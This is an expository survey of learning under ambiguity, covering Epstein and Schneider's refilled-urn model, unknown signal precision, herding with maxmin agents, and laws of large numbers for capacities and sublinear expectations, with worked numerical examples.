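$$\mathcal P_t=\Big\{\int \ell(\cdot\mid\theta)\,d\mu_t(\theta)\;:\;\mu_t \text{ survives the test},\ \ell\in\mathcal L\Big\}$$

In the refilled urns, if the coin ball is black with probability *m* and *k* of the other balls are black, the chance of drawing black is (*m* + *k*)/5. Because *k* can always be anything from 1 to 3, the range of this chance has a width of

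$$0.4+\frac{m_{\text{high}}-m_{\text{low}}}{5}$$

Learning about the coin ball can remove only the second term.

The test lets the agent discard theories about how past urns were filled if they fit the draws badly, but it does not narrow the possibilities for how the next urn will be filled. Each draw is evidence about the urn it came from as well as about the coin ball. If 30 of 50 draws were black, the agent has reason to think that many of the past urns held three other black balls, whatever the colour of the coin ball. But the next administrator knows nothing of those urns, so the agent's conclusions about them do not help it predict the next filling, and the whole set of likelihoods still applies to the next draw. Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, criticises discarding theories in hindsight, arguing that it can produce choices that contradict ambiguity aversion.

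Epstein and Schneider apply the maxmin rule to the resulting beliefs one period at a time, so that the agent's plans remain consistent. The set of beliefs does not depend on that rule, so an agent could instead apply the unanimity rule, which leaves preference gaps.

### Signals that create ambiguity

In this model, data can leave an agent with more ambiguity than it started with. Before any draw from the refilled urns, the probability that the coin ball is black is exactly ½. One black draw raises it to somewhere between 4/7 and 2/3, depending on what else was in the urn. Under unanimity, the agent's gap for a bet on the coin ball therefore goes from zero to about 0.095.

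Epstein and Schneider, in a 2004 draft of *Learning Under Ambiguity*, used this effect to construct an Ellsberg paradox that arises only from learning. The agent bets on the colour of the coin ball in a known urn or in an ambiguous one, and at first every bet wins with probability 0.5. After the agent sees one black ball from each urn, the coin ball in the known urn is black with probability 0.6. A maxmin agent now values a bet on black at 0.6 for the known urn and 0.57 for the ambiguous one, and a bet on white at 0.4 and 0.33 respectively. It prefers the known urn for both colours, which no single probability for the ambiguous coin ball could explain.

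In an example from outside the laboratory, the same draft describes several geologists who put the chance of a major earthquake in the next five years at between 1% and 4%. If a research breakthrough led them all to agree on 2%, a homeowner who had already averaged their estimates to 2% would have no reason to change anything. Most people, however, would feel more confident and might buy less insurance. If someone then discovered a new fault line and the geologists disagreed again, that confidence would disappear.

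More draws can widen the range further. Suppose 60% of the balls drawn are black and the agent keeps every theory. Its probability that the coin ball is black ranges from 0.37 to 0.82 after 5 draws, from 0.26 to 0.95 after 10, and from 0.11 to more than 0.99 after 20. The upper end comes from the theory that every urn held only one other black ball. Under that theory, each black draw doubles the odds that the coin ball is black, and each white draw cuts them by a quarter. The lower end comes from the theory that every urn held three other black balls, under which each black draw raises the odds by only a third and each white draw halves them. With every five draws, the odds grow by a factor of 4.5 under the first theory and shrink by about 40% under the second, so the same evidence moves the probability toward 1 under one theory and toward 0 under the other.

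The likelihood-ratio test eventually reverses this widening, because both stories fit the sample increasingly worse than the best one does. Epstein and Schneider plot the range for several thresholds. With α at 0.1, it runs from about 0.4 to 0.8 after five draws. With α at 0.001, it widens between the fifth and twentieth draws, then narrows as the sample grows. In another sample they plot, where the colours come in an irregular order, a run of mostly black balls between the fifth and eleventh draws narrows the range, and a white ball on the twelfth widens it again.

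### Where learning stops

The paper's main theorem describes the agent's beliefs after a very large number of signals. It assumes a finite list of hypotheses and a threshold α above 0. It also requires four conditions:

- The proportion of signals of each kind settles down to a fixed value.
- One hypothesis fits those proportions better than every other, when each may use whichever likelihoods suit it best.
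- At least one prior gives that hypothesis a positive probability.
- No prior gives it a positive probability below some fixed minimum.

Under these conditions, all surviving posteriors converge together to certainty about the best-fitting hypothesis, so after enough signals they nearly agree. The agent's beliefs about the next signal converge to the full set of likelihoods for that hypothesis. The signals need not come from a single fixed law, as long as their proportions settle.

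The theorem measures fit with a function *H*. Let φ(*s*) be the long-run proportion of signal *s*. For each kind of signal, the hypothesis may use the likelihood that makes that signal most probable:

$$H(\theta)=\max_{(\ell_s)}\sum_{s}\varphi(s)\,\log \ell_s(s\mid\theta)$$

Suppose 60% of the draws from the refilled urns are black. If the coin ball is black, the best-fitting story is that every black draw came from an urn with three other black balls, where black had a chance of 0.8, and every white draw came from an urn with only one, where white had a chance of 0.6. If the coin ball is white, the same fillings fit best, but the two chances trade places. So

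$$H(\text{black})=0.6\log 0.8+0.4\log 0.6\approx-0.338$$
$$H(\text{white})=0.6\log 0.6+0.4\log 0.8\approx-0.396$$

This small difference accumulates with every draw. After 100 draws, the sample is about 315 times as probable under the best story with a black coin ball as under the best story with a white one. The agent becomes sure that the coin ball is black, as it would for any proportion of black draws above one half.

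This certainty comes more from the test than from the data. A white coin ball with three other black balls in every urn would also produce 60% black draws, and so would a black coin ball with two other black balls in every urn. No amount of data could separate these two explanations. If an agent kept every theory, its probability of black on the next draw would end up between 0.2 and 0.8, a wider range than before it saw any data. The test discards the white-coin explanation because another explanation, in which each urn's filling is chosen to match the ball drawn from it, makes the sample far more probable, by a factor of almost a thousand after 20 draws. But the explanation with a black coin ball and two other black balls in every urn makes the sample no more probable than the white-coin explanation does, so the test discards it too.

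In the 2004 draft, Epstein and Schneider calculated that, without any test, the agent would learn the colour of the coin ball only if more than about 71% of the draws were black. If every urn held three other black balls, 80% of draws would be black with a black coin ball and 60% with a white one, and a sample starts to favour the higher figure at about 71%. Above that point, the draws support a black coin ball even under the theory least favourable to it.

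The agent can also become certain of something false. Suppose the coin ball is black but every administrator adds only one other black ball. Then 40% of the draws are black, and the agent becomes sure that the coin ball is white. Its range for the chance of black on the next draw is 0.2 to 0.6, which still includes the true chance of 0.4. If exactly half of the draws are black, the two hypotheses fit equally well and the theorem does not apply.

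### The gap that remains

When 60% of the draws are black and the agent is sure of a black coin ball, its probability that the next ball is black still ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. Under the unanimity rule, it has no preference between a bet on black and any sure payment between those two figures, however many more balls it draws. Before the first draw, the range was 0.3 to 0.7, so learning has raised both ends by 0.1 but left the width at 0.4.

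The agent doesn't prefer a bet on black to a bet on white. The expected utility of the bet on black minus that of the bet on white ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, so the agent would prefer black only if that bet came with a bonus of more than 0.2. A maxmin agent with the same beliefs values the bet on black at 0.4 and the bet on white at 0.2, so it chooses black.

With the refilled urns, the same data close the gap for a bet on the coin ball but not for a bet on the next draw. A gap therefore closes only if the options' payoffs depend on the part of the environment that the agent can learn.

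The width of the permanent gap depends on the agent's initial set of likelihoods, which the rules for filling the urns don't completely determine. An agent may think an administrator is unlikely to choose one of the extreme fillings. If the agent expects the average number of other black balls to be between 1.75 and 2.25, instead of anywhere from 1 to 3, the permanent range for black is 0.55 to 0.65 and the gap is 0.1. If the agent is sure the average is 2, it has a single likelihood and no gap remains.

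Epstein and Schneider call the end state time-invariant ambiguity. *A Central Limit Theorem for Sets of Probability Measures* (2020) describes beliefs of this kind, in which any likelihood in the set may govern the next experiment, whatever the earlier outcomes. An agent could hold the narrower view that the urns differ but earlier draws do not affect the contents of later ones. For a bet on a single future draw, both views give the same range.

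Some models with a single probability also describe learning that never ends, for instance when an economy switches between hidden states. But in those models the agent knows how likely each switch is, so it always has one probability for the next signal and no preference gap.

### An investor who never learns the average return

Stock returns are the paper's example of refilled urns outside the laboratory. The investor thinks of the mean return in each month as the sum of two parts. One is constant and the investor can learn it. The other changes from month to month for reasons the investor does not understand, but never exceeds a limit $\bar\lambda$ in either direction. After *t* months with an average return of $\bar r$, the investor's range for the mean is

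$$\Big[\;\bar r-\bar\lambda-\frac{\sigma b_\alpha}{\sqrt t}\;,\;\;\bar r+\bar\lambda+\frac{\sigma b_\alpha}{\sqrt t}\;\Big]$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns, and $b_\alpha=\sqrt{-2\log\alpha}$ grows as the test becomes more lenient. The last term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as the width of a confidence interval does, so the range narrows towards a width of $2\bar\lambda$ rather than zero.

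An investor who follows maxmin stays out of the stock market whenever their range for the equity premium, the expected return on stocks above the safe rate, includes zero, like the maxmin trader in Dow and Werlang's example. An investor with the same range who follows unanimity has no preference between staying out and taking a small position. In *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, Ilut and Schneider (2022) cite two laboratory asset market experiments in which people stayed out in this way.

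Epstein and Schneider fitted the model to American stock returns from 1926 to 2004, with α set to match a 5% significance test. When everything was learnable, the ambiguity-averse investor's share of wealth in stocks rose from 5.8% in December 1976 to 59.3% in December 2004, partly because a longer record had made the investor more confident. A comparable investor with a single prior showed no such trend, because its holdings depended only on its current estimate of the equity premium. That investor could have matched the ambiguity-averse investor's holdings at both dates only by starting in 1926 almost certain that the premium was about −6.4% a year.

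They then set $\bar\lambda$ at 0.001 a month, which leaves a permanent range of 2.4 percentage points a year. This lowered the investor's holdings by a similar amount throughout and kept it out of the market for long periods. If the premium were less than 1.2% a year, an investor that looked only one period ahead would stay out however much data it had. With a longer horizon, the investor may take a small position against its own estimate, as insurance against finding out that the premium is close to zero.

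With these numbers, sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, but after all 79 years it still adds about 4.2 percentage points a year on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.2 for the unlearnable part. The two would become equal only after about 960 years of data. Watching a real investor for a lifetime would therefore hardly reveal whether their ambiguity was permanent or just slow to fade.

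### What the model takes for granted

Epstein and Schneider admit that they have axioms for the general framework, in which an agent applies maxmin one period at a time, but none for the particular structure they added to describe learning. De Finetti's theorem on exchangeable observations supplies such a foundation for an agent with a single probability. Their model had no equivalent, though later work on exchangeability has supplied some of the missing foundations. They defend the structure as a plausible account of how someone could form beliefs about a complicated environment, and point out that anyone who applies the standard model also has to choose a particular prior that no axiom supports. Three years later, Epstein and Schneider (2010), in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets*, wrote that the literature still had no compelling axioms for learning under ambiguity, and they relied on thought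 experiments to compare the models.

The other weakness, which matters more for preference gaps, is that the model fixes in advance what the agent can and cannot learn, and the agent never revises this division. Suppose every administrator happens to add two black balls, and the coin ball is black. The draws are then exactly like draws from one fixed urn with three black balls. From the same data, an agent that believes the urn is fixed ends up with a 0.6 probability of drawing black, while an agent that believes administrators refill it ends up with a range of 0.4 to 0.8.

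Epstein and Schneider note that no finite sample can distinguish a process with a fixed law from many processes whose laws change, so the second agent is not overlooking proof that the urns are the same. Still, if a million draws looked in every respect like draws from one urn, many people would suspect that they were, and the model gives the agent no way to act on that suspicion. The standard model is equally rigid in the opposite direction, since its agent assumes that everything about the process can be learned.

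Epstein and Schneider argue that ambiguity can come from signals that are hard to interpret as well as from a lack of information, and that in some situations it should intuitively never vanish. They are replying to critics of ambiguity models, who have argued that ambiguity comes from a lack of information and so can only be short-lived. The refilled urns are a convincing example, but only because the agent knows from the story about the administrators which part it cannot learn. An investor has no such story. In their 2004 draft, Epstein and Schneider suggested that investors imagine having seen a very long record in which exactly half of the returns were high, and then ask what chance of heads would make a bet on a coin as attractive as a bet on a high return next quarter. The further their answer falls below one half, the more ambiguity they expect to remain permanently.

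## Is it enough that the precision of the sources is unknown?

With the refilled urns, an administrator could tilt every draw towards one colour. Many sources of information have a milder defect. A thermometer may be unbiased, but its owner may not know whether its typical error is one degree or two. Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, show that an agent using full Bayesian updating may never learn the temperature, however many such thermometers it reads, even though their errors should cancel.

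*Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2023) sets out a version of their model in which the agent wants to learn a number θ and has a single prior over it. Each signal is normally distributed around θ, with a variance that lies somewhere in a known range and may differ from one signal to the next. As signals accumulate, every posterior in the agent's set concentrates on a single value of θ, but the value differs across posteriors. These values fill an interval that doesn't shrink to a point.

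### Precise when high, imprecise when low

If a theory gives each signal a particular variance that does not depend on θ, Bayes' rule weights each signal by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Once the data outweigh the prior, the posterior centres on the weighted average of the signals.

The upper end of the interval comes from the theory that makes this average as high as possible. Extra weight on a reading pulls the average towards that reading. The highest average therefore gives the greatest weight to every reading above it and the least weight to every reading below it. If *m* is that average, the weighted deviations on its two sides must balance:

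$$w_{\text{high}}\sum_{x_i>m}(x_i-m)\;=\;w_{\text{low}}\sum_{x_i<m}(m-x_i)$$

Suppose five thermometers in one room read 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, and the best possible instrument has four times the precision of the worst. Counting the top two readings four times each gives an average of 20.82. The weighted deviations above and below 20.82 both come to about 5.45, so this is the upper end of the range of possible weighted averages. By symmetry, the lower end is 19.18.

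In a very large sample, expected deviations replace the sums. Let the readings have a standard deviation of 1 around the truth, let *r* be the ratio of the highest precision to the lowest, and let *z* be the distance from the truth to the upper end. With φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution, the balance becomes

$$r\,\big[\varphi(z)-z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big]=\varphi(z)+z\,\Phi(z)$$

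| Highest precision ÷ lowest | Upper end, in standard deviations above the truth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.72 |

Suppose a room is at 20 degrees and each thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, but the agent knows only that each standard deviation is between 1 and 2 degrees. After 10,000 readings, each of the agent's posteriors has a standard deviation of 0.02 degrees or less, but their centres range from 19.45 to 20.55 degrees. The agent's probability that the room is warmer than 20.3 degrees therefore ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. The agent had a single probability for this event before the first reading, so the data have widened its preference gap from zero to nearly the maximum. The gap is almost zero for a bet that the room is warmer than 21 degrees, because every posterior gives that a probability of almost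 0.

Under the maxmin rule, an agent that gains from a high θ acts on the lower end of the interval, as if good news were unreliable and bad news precise. An earlier version of Cheng's paper, *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022), connects this to a 2008 model by Epstein and Schneider in which θ is an asset's dividend and the signals are news reports of uncertain quality. Ambiguity about that quality changes the asset's price, and under full Bayesian updating the effect persists no matter how many reports arrive.

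Reshidi and colleagues also find that an agent guarding against the worst case generically ends up with the wrong estimate of the state. This problem doesn't show up in the thermometer example because the noise is symmetric. An agent that minimises its worst-case squared error picks the middle of the interval, which happens to be the truth. But if each degree of underestimation is penalised three times as heavily as a degree of overestimation, the agent's estimate settles permanently about 0.27 standard deviations too high. An agent with a single prior and the same penalties would also lean high at first, but would converge on the truth as its uncertainty disappeared.

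Even a small amount of ambiguity can lead to large errors, according to the same paper. One reason, shown in the table, is that the width of the interval is a multiple of the noise in a single signal, which averaging does not reduce. If monthly stock returns have a standard deviation of 5% and the highest possible precision is only 10% above the lowest, an investor's range for the mean return stays about 4.6 percentage points a year wide. That is almost twice as wide as the permanent range Epstein and Schneider gave their investor.

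### One unknown precision or many

Unknown precision does not keep the interval open unless the agent also allows precision to vary from reading to reading. If all the thermometers have the same precision, every reading gets the same weight, so the weighted average is the plain average whatever that precision is, and every theory leads to the truth.

Even then, the agent can reach the ends of the interval only with a list of precisions chosen after seeing the readings. If the list is fixed beforehand, the chance that its weighted average of 10,000 readings misses the true temperature by more than 0.05 degrees is less than one in ten thousand. As readings accumulate, the average for any such list converges to the truth with probability 1. But there are so many lists that, whatever the readings are, one of them marks all the high readings as precise and all the low ones as imprecise. Full Bayesian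 updating keeps that list, although it fits badly. After 100 readings, the simple theory that the room is at 20 degrees and every thermometer has a standard deviation of 1 already makes the data about six billion times as probable as that list does.

In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) explain the failure in the same way. The worst case in the Reshidi model is a separate data-generating process for each possible sample, which destroys the independence that the law of large numbers requires. If the agent faced a single worst case for all samples, it would learn the state completely, even if precision differed across signals. Che, Li and Luo contrast this failure with the result in *Efficient Learning from Ambiguous Information*, by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, where a maxmin agent eventually learns from signals of unknown precision.

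Both of those models assume that every signal carries some minimum amount of information, and full Bayesian updating depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose 10,000 sources answer a yes-or-no question, all with the same unknown accuracy, and 6,000 say yes. An agent that started at even odds and is sure the accuracy is at least 51% now has odds on "yes" of at least *e*⁸⁰ to 1. If the agent also allows that the sources may be guessing, its lowest probability for "yes" stays at ½, which leaves a gap of almost a half between its lowest and highest probabilities. A 60–40 split would be extremely unlikely if all the sources were guessing, but the agent never drops that possibility.

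Che and colleagues let accuracy range from 50% to 100% and avoid this result by changing the agent's aim. Before seeing the data, their agent chooses a rule for turning data into a single belief. It judges the rule by regret, which is how far its belief would fall short of the belief of an observer who knows the accuracy. After a single "yes", it believes "yes" with probability ¾, halfway between ½, the right belief if the source is guessing, and 1, the right belief if the source is infallible. For any fixed accuracy above 50%, the agent eventually learns the answer, but with *n* reports its error shrinks roughly like $e^{-C\sqrt n}$, slower than the informed observer's $e^{-Cn}$.

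No amount of data brings the worst-case regret to zero, though, because the accuracy that produces the most regret moves towards 50% as the sample grows. With 10,000 reports, an accuracy of 50.5% raises the expected number of correct answers by 50 over chance, which is one standard deviation. With a million reports, an accuracy of 50.05% also raises it by one standard deviation. So the agent can be sure of learning from any particular informative source given enough data, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

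### Learning from other people's choices

Reshidi and colleagues apply their model to an econometrician who learns by watching other people's actions and may overreact or underreact. Actions are harder to interpret than thermometer readings because each person's action may respond to earlier ones.

Economists usually study this with a model in which people choose one at a time between two options, and each wants the choice to match an unknown state. Each person sees all the earlier choices and one private signal. An information cascade begins when people follow their predecessors regardless of their own signals, so their choices reveal nothing new. In the standard model, the outcome depends largely on whether signals are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how far one signal can shift the odds. If signals are unbounded, someone eventually receives one strong enough to break any mistaken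 consensus, and people end up making the right choice.

*Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity* (Chen, 2026) models people who follow a maxmin rule and face ambiguity about the quality of other people's signals. With enough ambiguity, cascades occur almost surely, whatever the signals. Even minimal ambiguity can start a cascade when signals are bounded and can produce a wrong herd when they are unbounded.

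When signals are bounded, a cascade can begin after only two choices, even if the signals behind them were nearly uninformative. Suppose a signal can at most double or halve the odds, and people consider any signal quality within that limit possible. If the first two people choose option 1, their signals may have been strong or nearly uninformative, so the odds on state 1 range from 1 to 4. When a correct choice pays 1 and a wrong one 0, a maxmin agent acts on the geometric mean of the two ends, here 2. The third person's own signal can at most halve that to even odds, so it never gives a reason to choose option 2. The fourth person and everyone after are in the same position.

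In a supplement, Chen lets people randomise to protect themselves against ambiguity. They follow the unanimity rule, choosing an option outright only if every posterior makes its state the more likely one, and toss a fair coin when they have no preference. Suppose the first person chooses option 1 and the second chooses option 2. With the same limit on signals, the odds on state 1 now run from ½ to 2. The third person's signal can move this range to between 1 and 4, or to between ¼ and 1, but it cannot put the whole range on one side of even odds. The third person therefore has no preference whatever the signal is, and neither does anyone later in the queue. In Chen's model, such a cascade of coin tosses eventually starts with probability 1. The preference gap is then permanent for everyone, even though people could learn the state if they pooled their private signals and knew the signals'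 quality.

For a class of unbounded signals, the supplement gives an exact condition for complete learning. Each signal structure in this class has a number called its power, and very strong signals are more common when the power is lower. People learn the state if every structure they consider has a power at least as high as the true one's, and at least one has a power less than the true power plus 1.

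When the true power is 2, people who consider powers of 2 and 5 learn the state. People who consider 1.5 and 2 may herd on the wrong option, even though they consider the true power, because they give too much weight to a long run of identical choices. People who consider only 3 and 4 give their predecessors' choices too little weight, so someone always breaks away and choices never settle. If people already consider the true power, adding an overly pessimistic one, such as 5, does not prevent learning here, but adding an optimistic one, such as 1.5, can.

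### Doubts about reliability with a single prior

A Bayesian with one prior can also be unsure how good a source is. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, asked whether two such people will come to agree after seeing infinitely many signals. The usual theorems establishing agreement assume that both people know how probable each signal is in each state. Without that assumption, agreement can fail.

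Suppose two people think states A and B are equally likely and expect a source to report the true state about 80% of the time. They then see an endless series of reports, 60% of which say A. Either the state is A and the source is 60% accurate, or the state is B and the source is 40% accurate. Both explanations predict the same data, so the odds between them depend only on how likely each person initially thought the two accuracies were. These accuracies are 20 and 40 points below the expected 80%. If the first person's probability density for accuracy falls with the square of the distance from 80%, she ends with odds of 4 to 1 on A, or a probability of 0.80. If the second person's falls with the fourth power, he ends with odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

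Making both people more confident in the 80% figure doesn't help as long as their densities keep these shapes far from 80%. With normal densities it does help, because the odds on A grow without limit as confidence rises. In an earlier working paper, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz proved more generally that for families with heavy tails, such as the Pareto and *t* distributions, agreement can fail even in the limit where uncertainty about the signals disappears.

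Neither person has a preference gap, since each has one probability for A. But an agent that admits both priors has a gap of 0.14 for a bet on A, and more reports will not narrow it. Unlike the thermometers, this source may be misleading, so the problem is partial identification. If both people were sure that the accuracy exceeded 50%, a 60% share of reports for A would establish that A is true.

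Seeing only other people's choices can create an identification problem even when nobody is misleading anyone. *Learning About Informativeness* (Huang, 2026) studies Bayesians who act in sequence and all draw signals from one source, which is either informative or pure noise. An outside observer would eventually learn which it is from the signals, but may not from the choices alone.

In Huang's normal example, an informative source produces signals with a variance of 1 and a mean of +1 in the good state or −1 in the bad one. A noisy source produces signals with a mean of 0 in both states. If the noise has a variance above 1, extreme signals keep overturning every consensus, and an observer can infer from the endless switching that the source is uninformative. If the variance is below 1, people may settle on one option, as they would with an informative source, and the observer then can't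 tell which kind of source it is. When the source is informative, everyone eventually chooses correctly but may never be sure that they have.

These results depend on people initially considering the two states equally likely, so that following a worthless signal is no worse than ignoring it. If one state is more likely from the start, people who come to suspect the source choose that state regardless of their signals, and learning about the source fails.

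Here too, lasting uncertainty would produce a lasting gap if the observer had a set of priors. If the observer's initial probabilities that the source is informative run from 0.2 to 0.8, and the record of choices ends up favouring that hypothesis by only 3 to 1, the final probabilities run from 0.43 to 0.92.

By contrast, not knowing the quality of any individual source need not prevent learning if the agent knows the overall mix. In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026), each signal comes from a source drawn at random from a known distribution. A "source-aware" learner sees which source produced each signal, but a "source-blind" learner does not. The source-blind learner can still calculate how likely each signal is in each state by averaging over the sources, so it learns as long as that average is informative. With two states, two possible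 signals and no misleading sources, it needs at most on the order of 1/ε times as much data as the source-aware learner, where ε measures how far the average source is from being useless.

Suppose 1% of sources always report the true state and the rest guess. A source-aware learner waits for one of the reliable sources, and after about 300 reports it will name the right state 97.5% of the time. A source-blind learner has to detect that 50.5% of the reports are correct, which takes about 38,000 reports for the same success rate. More data still solves the problem in this case. It would not if half the sources always told the truth and half always lied, because reports would then split evenly in both states and the source-blind learner would learn nothing.

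### Which failures need ambiguity?

The thermometer result requires the precisions to be ambiguous, not just unknown. An agent with any single probability distribution over the possible lists of precisions would be certain in advance that it would learn the temperature, because the plain average of the readings reveals it. Cheng shows that an agent with ambiguous precisions can use the average too, if it gives up full Bayesian updating. So the gap comes from how the agent treats its theories, not from a lack of information in the data, and it isn't a limit on what can be learned from unreliable sources.

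Cascades, by contrast, already occur among ordinary Bayesians with bounded signals, and ambiguity makes them harder to avoid. But if private signals are unbounded and people know they are informative, a wrong herd can last forever only under ambiguity or a false model. People in such a herd must grow ever closer to certain of the wrong state, because otherwise a strong signal would eventually break it. A Bayesian who gives positive probability to the true state and the true signal structure has no chance of becoming certain of something false. Chen's agents can be misled even when the truth is in their set, because they also act on a theory that overrates their predecessors. Huang's Bayesians, who don't know whether their signals are informative, can also settle permanently on the wrong option, but only when the source is pure noise, and they never become certain that they are right.

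The failures in the Acemoglu and Huang papers do not require ambiguity. The observations leave a question open, and an agent with a single prior answers it with a number that permanently depends on that prior. An agent with several admissible priors gets a different number from each, which leaves a gap. Switching to the sample average would not close the gap, because the average is the same under the rival explanations. Closing it requires a different kind of evidence, such as occasional checks of the source against the truth or access to the signals behind other people's choices.

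## Do long-run frequencies settle when probabilities are imprecise?

In the thermometer example, the plain average of the readings reveals the temperature because of the law of large numbers. In Kolmogorov's version of the law, the running average of independent observations from one probability distribution with a finite mean converges to that mean with probability 1. For example, if a coin always has an even chance of landing heads, the share of heads will settle at one half.

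An agent facing ambiguity may not believe that its observations share one distribution. Suppose it believes only that each toss of a coin has some chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and that this chance may differ from toss to toss. In the long run the share of heads will stay between 0.4 and 0.6, but it may never settle on one value.

### Tosses in growing blocks

Let the chance of heads be 0.6 for the first 10 tosses, 0.4 for the next 100, 0.6 for the next 1,000, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last.

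| Tosses so far | Chance of heads in the latest block | Expected share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 110 | 0.4 | 0.418 |
| 1,110 | 0.6 | 0.582 |
| 11,110 | 0.4 | 0.418 |
| 111,110 | 0.6 | 0.582 |

Each new block makes up about nine-tenths of the record, so it pulls the running frequency most of the way to that block's chance. The noise from luck has a standard deviation of only 0.005 after 11,110 tosses. The frequency keeps swinging between about 0.42 and 0.58 forever.

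If each block is *r* times as long as the one before, the upper end of the swing is (0.6*r* + 0.4)/(*r* + 1). For *r* = 100 that is 0.598, and if the ratio itself keeps growing, the swings eventually cover the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6. If the blocks are equally long, *r* is 1 and the swings die out. The frequency then converges to 0.5, although no toss had a 0.5 chance of heads.

Tosses can have different chances of heads even if the long-run frequency converges to 0.5. The difference can sometimes be detected by comparing subsets of tosses. If the chance alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, for example, odd-numbered tosses come up heads 60% of the time and even-numbered ones 40%. But if someone secretly flips a fair coin before each toss to choose between the two chances, the results have exactly the same distribution as tosses of a fair coin, so no test of the results can tell them apart.

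### The law for capacities

Marinacci (1999), in *Limit laws for non-additive probabilities and their frequentist interpretation*, proved a law of large numbers for agents whose beliefs form a capacity ν, such as the lowest admissible probability of each event. The lower mean of an observation *X* is its Choquet integral, which for a non-negative *X* adds up the lowest probabilities of exceeding each level:

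$$\int X\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(X>t)\,dt$$

The upper mean is $-\int -X\,d\nu$. For a toss that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, these means are 0.4 and 0.6. With $\bar X_n$ for the average of the first *n* observations, the law is

$$\nu\Big(\int X_1\,d\nu\le\liminf_n \bar X_n\le\limsup_n \bar X_n\le-\int -X_1\,d\nu\Big)=1$$

The lim inf and lim sup are the lowest and highest values that the average keeps returning to. The agent is sure that both lie between the two means, even under the least favourable probability.

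Marinacci assumed that the observations are independent and identically distributed relative to ν, that ν is continuous and totally monotone, and that a further regularity condition holds. For a union of events, the inclusion–exclusion formula gives the exact value under an ordinary probability but only a lower bound under a totally monotone capacity. Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005), in *A strong law of large numbers for capacities*, needed only pairwise independence for bounded observations. They also did not need ν to be continuous when the observations are continuous functions or take finitely many values.

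Their proof uses a theorem of Gustave Choquet, which represents every capacity of this kind as ordinary chance that leaves some outcomes open. For the coin, chance makes 40% of the tosses heads and 40% tails, and leaves the other 20% open, to be determined by some unknown influence. By the ordinary law of large numbers, these three shares converge. The long-run frequency of heads must therefore lie between 40% and 60%, but whether it converges depends entirely on the open tosses.

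Dow and Werlang, in *Laws of large numbers for non-additive probabilities*, also found that they could not guarantee convergence, except when a true probability generates the draws. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2015) extended the law to stationary and ergodic processes, in which observations may depend on one another.

### Pooling does not remove ambiguity

Shige Peng developed a parallel theory based on expectations. A sublinear expectation assigns each payoff its highest expected value under the admissible probabilities:

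$$\hat{\mathbb E}[X]=\sup_{P}\mathbb E_P[X]$$

Suppose the observations are independent and identically distributed in Peng's sense, with a lower mean $\underline\mu$ and an upper mean $\overline\mu$. Fang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Limit theorems with rate of convergence under sublinear expectations*, state his law of large numbers for any payoff φ that changes at a bounded rate:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(\bar X_n)]\;\to\;\max_{\underline\mu\le y\le\overline\mu}\varphi(y)$$

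In the limit, the highest expected payoff is the payoff at the best point of the interval, and the lowest is the payoff at the worst point. Fang and colleagues also bound how far the average falls outside the interval. For the coin, the highest expected squared distance is at most 0.58/*n*, so after 10,000 tosses the typical distance is below 0.008. They also prove that if the two means differ, the averages do not converge to any random variable in the sense of this expectation.

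The law implies that diversification may not reduce ambiguity. A contract that pays the share of heads in the next million tosses has an expected value anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the same range as a bet on one toss. For a bet that most tosses will be heads, pooling widens the range. The probability of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6 for one toss, between about 0.02 and 0.98 for 101 tosses, and between almost 0 and almost 1 for 1,001. The range vanishes only for bets whose result is the same for every probability of heads in the interval, such as a bet that at least 39% of a very long run will be heads.

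Peng's law needs some control over extreme values. *Pseudo-independence, independence and related limit theorems under sublinear expectations* (2021) gives counterexamples in which only the first moment is finite and the law fails. *On the Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sublinear Expectations* (Kozlov, 2026) proves a strong law for non-negative observations under a weaker condition than earlier work. Cheng Hu had required a single integrable variable at least as large as every observation. Even the absolute values of normal draws don't meet this requirement, because they eventually exceed any bound. Kozlov instead divides the possible values into bands of width 1, takes the most that each band could contribute to the mean, and requires these maximum contributions to have a finite sum.

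### What independence means

With a single probability, independence has one meaning. With a set there are several, and the limit laws differ accordingly.

Marinacci's definition multiplies lowest probabilities, so the lowest probability of two heads is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and so is the lowest probability of heads followed by tails. Zhang (2026), in *The law of large numbers for non-additive capacities without continuity*, explains that this definition is too weak to determine what the averages do inside the interval. Pedro Terán showed in 2014 that the values the averages keep returning to may fill the interval or only part of it. He also refuted Marinacci's 1999 claim that the highest probability of the average being close to either end of the interval approaches 1.

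Zhang proves that claim for a stronger notion, Fubini independence, which Paolo Ghirardato introduced in 1997. It requires the joint capacity to agree with repeated integration for a certain class of events. Under some continuity conditions, each of three events then has a highest probability of 1: the averages keep returning to every point of the interval, they converge to its lower end, and they converge to its upper end. An agent with these beliefs therefore gives "the average converges" a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. Zhang leaves open whether the same holds for convergence to any chosen point in between.

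Zhang's version of the basic law requires much weaker assumptions. The highest probability that several observations all exceed given levels must be at most a fixed multiple of the product of the highest probabilities that each exceeds its own level, and likewise for falling below given levels. This condition holds whenever the observations are independent under every admissible probability. Zhang also does not assume total monotonicity or continuity, and the lowest probabilities from an ordinary set of priors may have neither property.

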